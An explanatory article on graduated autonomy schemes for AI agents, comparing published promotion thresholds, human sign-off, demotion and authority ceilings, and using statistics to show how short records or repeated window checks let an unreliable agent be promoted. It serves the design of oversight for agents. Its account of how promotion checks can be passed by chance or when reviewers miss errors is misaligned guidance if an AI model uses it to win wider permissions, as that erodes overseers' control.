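# Graduated permissions for AI agents and the rules for earning them

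## What is a graduated autonomy scheme?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that acts in other systems, for example by editing files, sending messages or moving money. A graduated autonomy scheme is a set of rules under which such an agent starts with few permissions, gains more as it builds a record of reliable work, and loses permissions when its work goes wrong. Most of the literature dates from 2026, and it consists largely of proposals and simulations, with little data from agents in daily use.

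For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle 40 customer refunds a day. At first the agent only drafts a decision on each claim, and an employee issues the refund by hand. Later the agent issues each refund itself after an employee approves it. Later still it issues refunds up to a limit, say $100, without approval and hands larger claims to an employee.

### The parts of a scheme

A *tier* is a level of permission that sets what the agent may do and what a person must approve or review. The refund agent has three tiers. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) propose four in *The Agentic Company OS*, a position paper on how companies might run agents. At "shadow", the agent only drafts, and at "assist", a person approves every draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent executes and a person spot-checks a fraction of the work, and at "full", people only audit afterwards. They assign a tier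 to each skill, so a sales agent can assess new leads at "full" while handling contract negotiations at "shadow".

The step from drafting to acting is usually the biggest, because people can throw a draft away. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) count drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, and want stricter controls on irreversible tasks. Similarly, a shop will struggle to get a refund back once the money is in the customer's account.

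*Promotion* is a move to a tier with wider permissions, and the *threshold* is the stated condition for it. The condition may be a *waiting period* (a minimum calendar time at the tier), an amount of *exposure* (relevant work done at the tier), or a performance score. The same waiting period can produce different amounts of exposure. In thirty days, an agent handling 40 refunds a day completes 1,200, while one at a smaller shop handling four a day completes 120. Many thresholds therefore combine these conditions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, requires verified performance over a minimum number of review cycles.

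The *record* is the logged history of work, corrections and incidents used to decide a promotion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record for each class of action because the risks differ. A team can often undo a service restart with another restart, whereas deleting a branch changes the code repository. The work counted must also come from the same tier. The refund agent's 1,200 clean refunds for late parcels are therefore little evidence of how it will handle claims that look like fraud, and refunds that an employee checked first are weak evidence of how it will handle refunds that nobody checks.

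*Demotion* is a move to a tier with narrower permissions. Designers tend to make demotion faster than promotion and to let it happen without human involvement. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, demotion follows automatically from a verified incident or a sustained fall in reputation. Larsen and Moghaddam let only a person raise a skill's tier, but they let a simple fixed program lower it after a severe regression.

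An *authority ceiling* is a policy limit that an agent cannot raise, however good its record. Larsen and Moghaddam's examples are legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold. If the shop treats its $100 limit as a ceiling, a $2,000 claim still goes to an employee even after the agent has handled ten thousand small refunds without error. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, states the rule formally as containment, meaning that every action the agent's current authority permits must also be one that the ceiling permits. Tiers are a simplification, because in the same formalism authority has several dimensions, and some changes widen one while narrowing another. If the shop raised the money limit but withdrew the right to refund foreign orders, the agent's new authority would be neither higher nor lower than its old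 one, so a single ranking of tiers could not represent the change.

The last part is the *reset*, in which an agent loses all or part of its record after a change to its model, tools or task. Shajari says a changed agent should not keep its earlier authority merely because it keeps its old identity. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, is less strict, and an agent loses its level after a model upgrade only if fresh tests or production data push a metric past its limit.

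### Capability and permission

A graduated scheme changes what an agent is allowed to do (its permissions) without changing what it is able to do (its capabilities). A "capability tier" in such a scheme is therefore a level of permission, despite its name.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil assesses what an AI system can do separately from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first rate the system's capability on a five-level scale. They then weigh risk, reversibility and accountability, and choose a permission level on a second five-level scale that is no higher than the capability level. One deployed system finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It has level 4 capability because it can plan and run a whole repair from a general goal. The company limits it to level 3 permission, where a person supervises and approves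 consequential actions, because a careless job to reload missing data can corrupt systems downstream. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has level 3 capability but level 2 permission, which limits it to giving advice, because actions in a well are largely irreversible and reading the reports correctly takes engineering judgement.

Zheng and colleagues add that the company could move the first system between levels 2 and 3, in either direction, without rating its capability again. So a promotion doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved. For example, the shop might widen the refund agent's permissions because it has found a quick way to cancel a wrong refund.

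*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can have a lot on simple, well-scoped tasks. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. Tiers usually combine autonomy and agency, but when the refund agent goes from acting with approval to acting alone, its tools stay the same and only the supervision changes.

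The distinction is harder to measure than to state. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, draws it in similar terms but reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

Capability thresholds and staged release are described in similar terms to graduated autonomy but work differently. AI developers set capability thresholds for their models, and when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. Reaching a promotion threshold, by contrast, loosens control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, Knight First Amendment Institute web edition) cites versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024 and early 2025, both of which used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a marker of risk.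 Staged release widens the set of users, for instance from staff to a few customers to everyone. The shop could put every customer's claim through the refund agent and still limit the agent to drafting.

### Five user roles, and no route between them

Feng and colleagues' levels are a common reference point for later schemes. They hold the agent fixed (same model, same tools, same computer) and give it the same request each time, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role varies:

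1. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a document on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit the plan directly, and can take over at any moment.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and executes. The user can comment and ask for changes but may have no means of taking control.
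4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck, or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
5. As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The refund agent comes closest to level 4, Feng and colleagues' approver level, in its last tier, when it settles small claims alone and brings only the large ones to an employee. An agent that waits for an employee to approve every refund is below level 4, because Feng and colleagues count an agent that must consult its user before each action as having low autonomy.

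The levels do not specify how an agent moves from one to the next. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, make the same criticism of autonomy taxonomies in general. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, a framework for teams of people and AI systems, likewise finds that the guidance for such teams has no formal model of what to delegate at each level or when to demote an AI system.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it. These rules provide something like a ceiling and a reset. But the outside body decides on the basis of private tests and the developer's written case, so a year of clean work does not formally count in its decision.

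### What counts as evidence, and who decides

Any rule for promotion has to specify what counts as evidence (time served, exposure, or a performance score) and whether a fixed rule or a person makes the decision based on that evidence. People often treat these as one question.

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, study a rule with no person in it. At each interval a program computes a readiness score

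g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

where T is the current estimate of trust in the agent, S is its operational stability and R is the risk of the situation, each between 0 and 1. Cut-offs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the scale into six levels of authority. The agent rises one level when its score has stood at least 0.05 above the top of its current level for three intervals in a row. If the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, the agent drops at once to the level that the new score supports, unless it is already at or below that level.

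Shihab and colleagues chose these numbers without calibrating them on real agents. With these weights the score cannot exceed 0.80, but promotion to the top level requires 0.85, so no agent can earn it. And because only a sudden drop triggers demotion, an agent that deteriorates slowly keeps its authority. In the simulations, an agent that deteriorated suddenly held more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 intervals out of the 20 in the degraded phase. When the same decline was gradual, the average was between 15.9 and 18.9 intervals.

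In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a person must authorise every promotion, but the evidence required changes after the first stage. The agent starts by only observing, so it has no output to score, and it becomes eligible for promotion after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a window of consecutive work. The rate must be below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If a validated quality scorer exists, enough outputs must also pass it.

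Suppose the shop uses windows of 200 refunds, which take five days each. Six corrections in a window make a rate of 3%, and the shop compares that with the window 15 days before. (Read literally, the demand for improvement would hold back an agent that never needed a correction, since zero is not lower than zero.)

Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of promotion:

| | A fixed rule decides | A person decides |
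|---|---|---|
| **Evidence is time or exposure** | Automatic, not merit-based. The refund agent moves up after 30 days, whatever its error rate. | Not automatic, and no measured merit. Weber and Taneja's first step: an observation period, then authorisation. |
| **Evidence is performance** | Automatic and merit-based. Shihab and colleagues' rule: three qualifying scores in a row. | Merit-based, not automatic. Weber and Taneja's later steps: a low and falling correction rate, then authorisation. |

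"Automatic" describes who decides on a promotion and "merit-based" describes what the decision is based on, so a promotion can be both, as in the lower left cell of the table. People who contrast the two are probably thinking of diagonally opposite cells, promotion by the calendar and promotion by a reviewer who has looked at the results.

A scheme can also combine the cells in a *hybrid rule*, which requires a waiting period, a performance bar and a human decision. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) uses this kind of rule. Under a hybrid rule, the refund agent might need 30 days at its tier, a correction rate below 2% and approval from the head of customer service before it could issue its first refund alone.

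## What thresholds do published schemes for AI agents set?

The Agentic Trust Framework is a fully specified hybrid rule that even states who must sign each promotion. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released it in February 2026 as an open specification. Other schemes count decisions instead of weeks or compute a score, and some describe the required evidence without putting a number on it. None of these schemes bases its numbers on data or a statistical argument.

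### The Agentic Trust Framework

The framework's four levels take their names from jobs. An *Intern* reads data and writes reports but cannot change anything. A *Junior* agent recommends actions, and a person approves each one before it runs. A *Senior* agent acts within fixed limits, such as a cap on customer refunds, and notifies people afterwards. A *Principal* works alone within its domain and passes only unusual cases to a person.

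For each promotion the agent must pass five gates, which cover performance, security, business value, incidents and sign-off:

| | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance: minimum time at the lower level** | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| **Performance: accuracy** | no bar | above 95% | above 99% |
| **Performance: availability** | above 99% | above 99.5% | above 99.9% |
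| **Security** | vulnerability assessment, configuration audit | the same, plus a penetration test | the same, plus adversarial testing |
| **Business value** | success metrics, a baseline, stakeholder sign-off | the same, plus a return-on-investment calculation | as for Senior |
| **Incidents** | no critical incidents | no critical incidents, causes analysed, fixes verified | as for Senior |
| **Who signs** | technical owner, business owner | the same, plus the security team | the same, plus the risk committee |

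The waiting periods add up to 14 weeks, so no agent can reach Principal sooner. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't explain why it chose waits of 2, 4 and 8 weeks, or the figures of 95% and 99%. Its post also doesn't define a critical incident. Lesser incidents evidently don't block a promotion, since the gate requires an account of their causes and fixes.

The framework sets no minimum number of tasks. In four weeks at Junior, a refund agent that drafts 40 decisions a day produces 1,120, but an agent that makes ten recommendations in the same period is also eligible. The requirement to be correct more than 95% of the time is stricter for agents that make few recommendations. An agent with 20 or fewer needs a perfect score, because 19 correct out of 20 is exactly 95%.

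The post's text also describes the 95% bar as a "recommendation acceptance rate", the share of recommendations that people approve, but its table of gates describes it as accuracy. These measures can differ. Suppose the refund agent drafts 1,000 decisions, 60 of them wrong, and the employee notices and rejects only 20 of the 60. The acceptance rate is 98%, but the accuracy is 94%. The agent meets the bar for acceptance but not for accuracy because the employee missed 40 errors.

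An acceptance threshold also needs a baseline, because people approve most of what agents ask for. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article on agent security, reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. If people approve any agent's requests at about that rate, a 95% threshold is only two points above the baseline. The comparison is loose, since a permission request usually covers a single step and a recommendation may cover a whole decision.

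A Senior agent acts first and notifies people later, so there is no longer an acceptance rate, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the actions were right. The post does not explain who does this or how many actions they check. The only requirement in its running text is eight weeks without a critical incident, and the 99% figure appears only in the table.

The only worked case concerns an unnamed healthcare IT team, which adopted the framework after an over-privileged automated workflow caused a near-miss. Its agent spent two weeks as an Intern, summarising operational data and flagging possible problems. It then spent four weeks as a Junior, proposing fixes, each of which needed a person's approval. The team approved more than 95% of the recommendations without modification. The account does not include the number of recommendations and reports no promotion beyond Junior, so it does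 not show what happens when an agent that has passed the 95% bar starts to act alone.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane*, released for open peer review in June 2026, keeps the framework's four levels and uses them to put its wider plan for governing agents into practice.

### Counting decisions, scores and cycles

Software teams release code through an automated pipeline that builds it, tests it and rolls it out, often to a small share of users first (a "canary" release). Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose letting agents make decisions in that pipeline, such as whether to undo a bad release. At tier T0 the agent only recommends, and at T1 a person approves each action. At T2 it acts alone within narrow bounds, for instance by undoing a canary release that reaches at most 20% of traffic. At T3 it can act fully,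 subject to a kill switch and continuous audit. The thresholds are:

- T0 to T1: 85% accuracy over 30 decisions.
- T1 to T2: 90% "approval alignment" over 50 actions.
- T2 to T3: a 95% success rate over 100 deployments, with no policy violations.

In whole numbers, the agent may get at most four of the 30 decisions wrong, then five of the 50 actions, then five of the 100 deployments. The percentages are not directly comparable, because accuracy measures whether a recommendation was right, approval alignment measures whether people agreed with it, and success rate measures how the deployment turned out.

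A required number of tasks can also act as a waiting period. Baqar and colleagues report 3.2 deployments a day for their augmented pipeline, and at that rate 100 deployments would take about 31 days.

The paper's case study covers a web service with about 5,000 concurrent sessions. The agents spent two weeks at T0, two at T1 and four at T2. They never reached T3, so the 95% threshold was not tested. The paper lists the tiers by week but does not report whether the agents had met the 30-decision and 50-action thresholds when they moved up. It describes the results as "anonymized/simulated" and gives two rates at which people overrode the agents, 12.6% in the table and 14.3% in the text. If an override counts as a disagreement, both rates imply less than the 90% alignment that T2 requires, although they may combine data from all eight weeks.

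AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post from Amazon's cloud business, uses a single score instead. A program rates the agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20% each; and efficiency makes up 15%. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, whatever its test results, and the higher tiers begin at 41, 71 and 91. To move up, an agent must hold a score of 46, 76 or 96, which is 5 points above the start of the next tier, for a full 50-action window. AWS mentions no human approval.

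Without a waiting period, promotion can be quick. If an agent had to build a fresh score at each tier and then hold it for a full window, it would need about 300 actions to reach the top. At 40 actions a day, that would take just over a week, compared with at least 14 weeks under the Agentic Trust Framework.

Averaging also lets strong results in one area offset weak ones in another. Suppose the accuracy figure is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly. An agent with 85% accuracy and full marks on everything else scores

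0.25 × 85 + 0.75 × 100 = 96.25

which is enough for full access. The Agentic Trust Framework asks for 99% accuracy at the equivalent step.

AWS guards against the worst version of this by setting a separate minimum score for safety and capping the safety score when operators reject the agent's actions. A 30% rejection rate caps safety at 70. If operators caught and rejected all the errors in the example, safety would fall to 85 and the total to 93.25, too low for promotion. Whether the agent is promoted therefore depends on how many of its errors operators notice.

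Bara requires an agent to complete at least three review cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third. A cycle's length depends on the team. With the two-week work periods in Bara's example, an agent needs at least 32 weeks to reach the top tier. The agent must also have made no critical errors and kept its error rate below the tier's limit, which Bara does not specify.

Bara also requires someone to confirm, before a promotion, that the team can carry out the checks the new tier calls for. An agent with a perfect record stays at its current tier if nobody has time to sample its work. Where an error could cause legal, financial, safety or reputational harm, Bara's decision matrix allows nothing above the second tier, in which a person reviews everything before delivery.

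### The Digital Apprentice formula

Weber and Taneja write their threshold as a formula. After the observation stage, the agent drafts each skill in a sandbox (L0), then produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect (L1), and finally executes the skill alone under monitoring (L2). The formula governs the steps from L0 to L1 and from L1 to L2:

promote if and only if C1 and C2 and (Q1 or no validated scorer exists) and H = 1

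C1 requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, and C2 requires it to be no higher than a fixed limit. The windows do not overlap. Q1 requires at least a proportion p of the outputs in the window to reach a minimum score from the quality scorer. H equals 1 once a person has authorised the promotion.

In the shop example, each window again covers 200 refunds, and the limit in C2 is 4%. The employee corrects 14 refunds in the first window, then 11, 9 and 6, which gives rates of 7%, 5.5%, 4.5% and 3%. After the fourth window, the agent satisfies both C1 (3% is below 7%) and C2 (3% is below 4%). If it also passes any quality scorer, the head of customer service can promote it. The comparison in C1 needs four windows, so the agent can't be promoted on this evidence until after 800 refunds, or 20 days at 40 a day.

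C1 suits an agent that is still learning but works badly for one that has settled at a good level. If the true correction rate is steady at 2%, one window has fewer corrections than another only by chance. The agent then passes C1 slightly less than half the time, because a tie counts as a failure, so C1 in effect delays it by a random amount.

Weber and Taneja specify only one number, the gap of three windows, which they say allows for normal variance while still detecting real improvement. They give no calculation to support it, and no values for the window length, the correction limit, the minimum score or the proportion p. They acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and they recommend planting known errors as a test.

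Their pilot tested output quality. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, with one language model writing answers and another grading them on six qualities, such as grounding and actionability. The average grade was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from a professional's published material, and 0.957 after it had turned that material into explicit guidance on method and style. The average fell to 0.930 for prompts on a new topic, and a change of technique restored it to 0.957. No skill changed tier during the pilot, so it provides no evidence on whether agents that meet the formula go on to work reliably.

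### Schemes that leave the number open

Larsen and Moghaddam also attach trust to skills, and they describe how to record and enforce it in more detail than how to award it. The company writes each skill's trust level into the header of the text file that describes the skill. No language-model agent may edit the level. Every change enters the version history as a signed entry, so an auditor can see who raised a level and when. Before a skill acts on an outside system, ordinary program code checks its level.

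Larsen and Moghaddam give no threshold to the person who decides when to raise a level, and they say that how outcomes should change a level is an open question. The main measure in their adoption plan is "time-to-full-autonomy", checked against how often skills get worse and how often the company has to reverse changes. A manager judged on that measure has a reason to promote early, and the scheme doesn't require a minimum record before promotion.

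Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The five levels run from "advisory", where the agent suggests and a person executes, to "self-improving", where the agent can revise its own procedures. Promotion depends on five measures:

- the share of incidents that the agent resolves correctly without help
- the average time it takes to resolve one
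- the share of its actions that were unnecessary or wrong
- how often the system has to undo its actions
- how often people override it

The agent must meet a threshold on all five for a minimum evaluation period, but Malik gives neither the thresholds nor the period.

The omission matters because this scheme, unlike the Digital Apprentice or Bara's framework, has run in production. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, reports that the system resolves over 90% of well-understood faults without a person and takes unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases. Malik gives no incident counts or history of promotions, so a reader cannot tell what record the agents had when they gained more authority.

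*Soei* relies on tests more than on time served. A coding agent gains a level for a class of task when its scorecard on a fixed set of reference tests meets the gate for that level. Some gates are exact. For example, an agent may hand back edits without approval of each step only if every claim about its work is verified or explicitly flagged. Other gates require a metric to meet a "target" that the proposal doesn't specify.

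Two further frameworks give only a direction. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) makes progress depend on demonstrated reliability, alignment and operational safety, with no measure for any of them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) is more formal. It concerns testing in simulation, and it requires that a higher level of autonomy always bring both more test scenarios and a higher pass mark. If S is the number of scenarios and θ the pass mark, then for any level j above level i,

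S(j) > S(i) and θ(j) > θ(i)

Baqar and colleagues' scheme fits this rule, because both the number of cases (30, 50 and 100) and the pass mark (85%, 90% and 95%) rise with each tier. The AWS scheme does not, because its window stays at 50 actions in every tier. The rule requires only that the numbers rise, so tests of 10, 11 and 12 scenarios with pass marks of 51%, 52% and 53% would satisfy it. The paper presents the rule as an axiom and treats the actual values as "engineering inputs".

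### The numbers side by side

The table leaves out the two frameworks that give only a direction. It includes Shihab and colleagues' runtime rule for comparison.

| Scheme | Unit of evidence | Number | Who decides | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Weeks, accuracy, incidents | 2, 4 and 8 weeks; above 95%, then above 99%; no critical incidents | Technical and business owners, later also the security team and risk committee | Stated only |
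| Baqar and colleagues | Decisions, actions, deployments | 85% of 30; 90% of 50; 95% of 100 with no policy violations | Not specified; expert review and automated tests validate the record | Stated only |
| AWS | Weighted score over the last 50 actions | 46, 76 and 96 out of 100 | A fixed rule | Stated, as a "starting template" |
| Bara | Review cycles, errors | 3, 5 and 8 cycles; no critical errors; error limit left open | The team, at its regular review | Stated, as "reasoned estimates" |
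| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate per window, optional quality score | Comparison with three windows earlier; other values left open | A person, once the agent meets the conditions | Reason given for three windows, no calculation |
| Shihab and colleagues | Readiness score per interval | 0.05 above the top of the current level, three times in a row | A fixed rule | Stated, without calibration on real agents |
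| Larsen and Moghaddam | Not specified | None | A person | No number to derive |
| Malik | Five performance measures over a minimum period | None given | A fixed rule | No number to derive |
| *Soei* | Scorecard on reference tests | Some exact conditions, some blank targets | A fixed rule | Stated or left open |

Schemes can require very different amounts of work for the same step. If the refund agent handles 40 refunds every day, the work it must do before it stops needing approval for each one depends on the scheme. Baqar and colleagues require 50 refunds, which takes a day and a quarter (their evaluation plan also keeps an agent in each phase for at least two weeks, or 560 refunds). The Agentic Trust Framework's four weeks amount to 1,120 refunds, and Bara's five cycles, at two weeks each, amount to 2,800. The largest figure is 56 times the smallest, and no author gives an argument that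 would settle which is closer to right. The frequent use of 95% does not help much either, because it is the threshold for leaving human approval in one scheme and for gaining full autonomy in another.

### What users do without a rule

Many people who use agents have no scheme and decide for themselves when to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users must approve every action by default but can switch to automatic approval.

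Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The increase was gradual, with no sign of a common threshold for switching to it. Even fairly new users, in about a fifth of their sessions, gave the agent a freedom that the AWS scheme would withhold from any agent without a record.

Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, in which new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people move from something like the Junior level to something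 like the Senior level, and still watch the agent afterward.

The data also fit other readings. Anthropic cautions that part of the shift may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences, because manual approval is the default. Someone who always wanted an independent agent might take a few weeks to find the setting, and the switch would then look like growing trust. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

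Heavy users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with the agent would probably have stopped long before reaching 750 sessions.

A second set of figures, from companies that build on Anthropic's models, suggests that supervision does not increase with difficulty. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

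Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and it didn't compare how many harmful errors got through with and without automatic approval. Its study therefore shows when users relaxed their control, but not whether they did so too early or too late.

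## How many clean runs justify a promotion?

The published schemes don't derive their thresholds, but a short calculation based on the number of tasks and failures in an agent's record gives the highest plausible failure rate.

### The zero-failure bound

If an agent fails each task with the same probability p, independently of the other tasks, the probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, so 100 clean runs are weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. Its chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure is slightly less than 5%.

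The *95% upper bound* is the failure rate at which a clean record would have exactly a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

An agent therefore needs 299 clean runs to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to support a claim of below 0.1%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is roughly 3/n. At 40 refunds a day, the refund agent reaches 299 runs in eight days and 2,995 in 75. At the smaller shop, which has four refunds a day, it takes 75 days to reach 299 and just over two years to reach 2,995.

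If the agent may fail once, the equation gains a term for the chance of exactly one failure:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For a 1% failure rate, n rises from 299 to 473. The table gives the number of runs needed for other rates and allowances.

| Failure rate to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
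| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Allowing one failure makes the test longer but less likely to reject a good agent. An agent that fails one task in a thousand, a tenth of the 1% limit, has only a 74% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. With 473 tasks and one failure allowed, the agent's chance of passing is 92%.

Before it starts counting, the shop has to choose how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans for 299 clean refunds, sees one failure, and then decides to continue to 473. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% can now pass with either no failures in 299 refunds or one in 473, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

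### What the published thresholds leave open

Baqar and colleagues let an agent take full control of a release pipeline after 100 deployments with no policy violations. With that record, the violation rate could still be as high as 2.95% per deployment (the 95% upper confidence bound). At the 3.2 deployments a day they report, that would mean a violation about every 11 days.

Their first threshold, 85% accuracy over 30 decisions, leaves more open. An agent with 26 correct decisions passes at 87%. The 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 69% to 96%, so the agent could be wrong almost a third of the time or only once in 25 decisions. (An interval of this kind allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the upper bound puts the whole 5% at one end.)

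The next table applies the upper bound to records that barely meet a published threshold. The last row assumes the refund agent handles 40 claims a day for the four weeks the Agentic Trust Framework requires at Junior level.

| Record | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong decisions in 30 | 13% | 28% |
| 5 disagreements in 50 actions | 10% | 20% |
| 5 failures in 100 deployments | 5% | 10% |
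| No violations in 100 deployments | 0% | 3% |
| No critical incidents in 1,120 refunds | 0% | 0.27% |

At 40 refunds a day, the bound in the last row corresponds to one critical incident every nine days. At any steady volume, a clean period cannot rule out a rate that would produce, on average, about three incidents in a period of that length.

These bounds assume the best case, in which the agent never changes, its tasks are independent, and it behaves the same way after promotion. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends the calculation as a check on overoptimism. A record too short to support a claim under these assumptions is also too short when they don't hold.

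### Repeated checks

The calculation also assumes that someone looks at the record once. Many schemes look repeatedly and promote the agent the first time it passes.

Suppose the shop requires at least 95% of decisions to be correct in a window of 50. The agent must then get 48 right, since 47 is only 94%. If its true accuracy is 90%, it passes a given window with probability

0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9^48 ≈ 0.11

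where the terms are the chances of no errors, one error and two errors. An 11% chance of a wrong promotion may seem tolerable. But if the shop checks 12 separate windows, the agent passes at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.11)^12 ≈ 0.76

Twelve windows cover 600 refunds, or 15 days of work, so an agent that makes errors at twice the allowed rate will probably be promoted within about two weeks. Rolling windows make this worse, because recalculating after every task gives the agent many more than 12 chances to pass. AWS's requirement that an agent hold its score for another 50 actions reduces the problem but does not remove it.

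The simplest remedy is a fixed test date. The shop announces that it will examine the 50 refunds up to 30 June and ignore good streaks before then, which keeps the chance of a wrong promotion at 11%.

Larger windows further reduce the chance that an agent below the bar passes by luck. With a window of 200 refunds, the 90% agent has only a 0.8% chance of passing the 95% bar. If the shop checks three such windows in a row, covering the same 600 refunds, the agent has about a 2.4% chance of passing at least one. Larger windows also help good agents. An agent with 97% accuracy has an 81% chance of passing with a window of 50 and a 96% chance with a window of 200.

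A sequential test lets the shop check after every refund while still limiting the chance of promoting a bad agent. The score starts at 1 and compares two possible agents, a good one that errs 3% of the time and a bad one that errs 10% of the time. Each correct refund multiplies the score by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.078, and each error multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. The shop promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

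Each correct refund multiplies the score by 1.078 and each error multiplies it by 0.3, so the average score for an agent that errs 10% of the time stays at 1 however many refunds it handles (0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1). Because the score is also never negative, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching the passing score of 20, so at most 5% of such agents will ever pass. An agent that makes no errors passes after 40 refunds, and each error adds about 16 to the number of correct refunds it needs. An agent that errs 3% of the time needs a little over 80 refunds on average. Distinguishing a 3% error rate from 5% in the same way takes just over 600 on average.

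### Failures too rare to count

These numbers are manageable when the failure is a wrong refund. They become impractical when the failure is rare and severe.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure formula to automated vehicles. In 2013, road deaths in the United States ran at 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

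ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. For comparison, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million miles are a minimum because they assume no deaths. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, the same zero-failure test takes only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

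An agent's record has the same weakness. To get evidence that the refund agent exposes a customer's bank details less than once in 100,000 refunds, the shop would need about 300,000 clean refunds, which would take more than 20 years at 40 a day. Reviewers can measure how often the agent makes ordinary mistakes within weeks, but in that time they would learn almost nothing about how often it makes the most damaging one.

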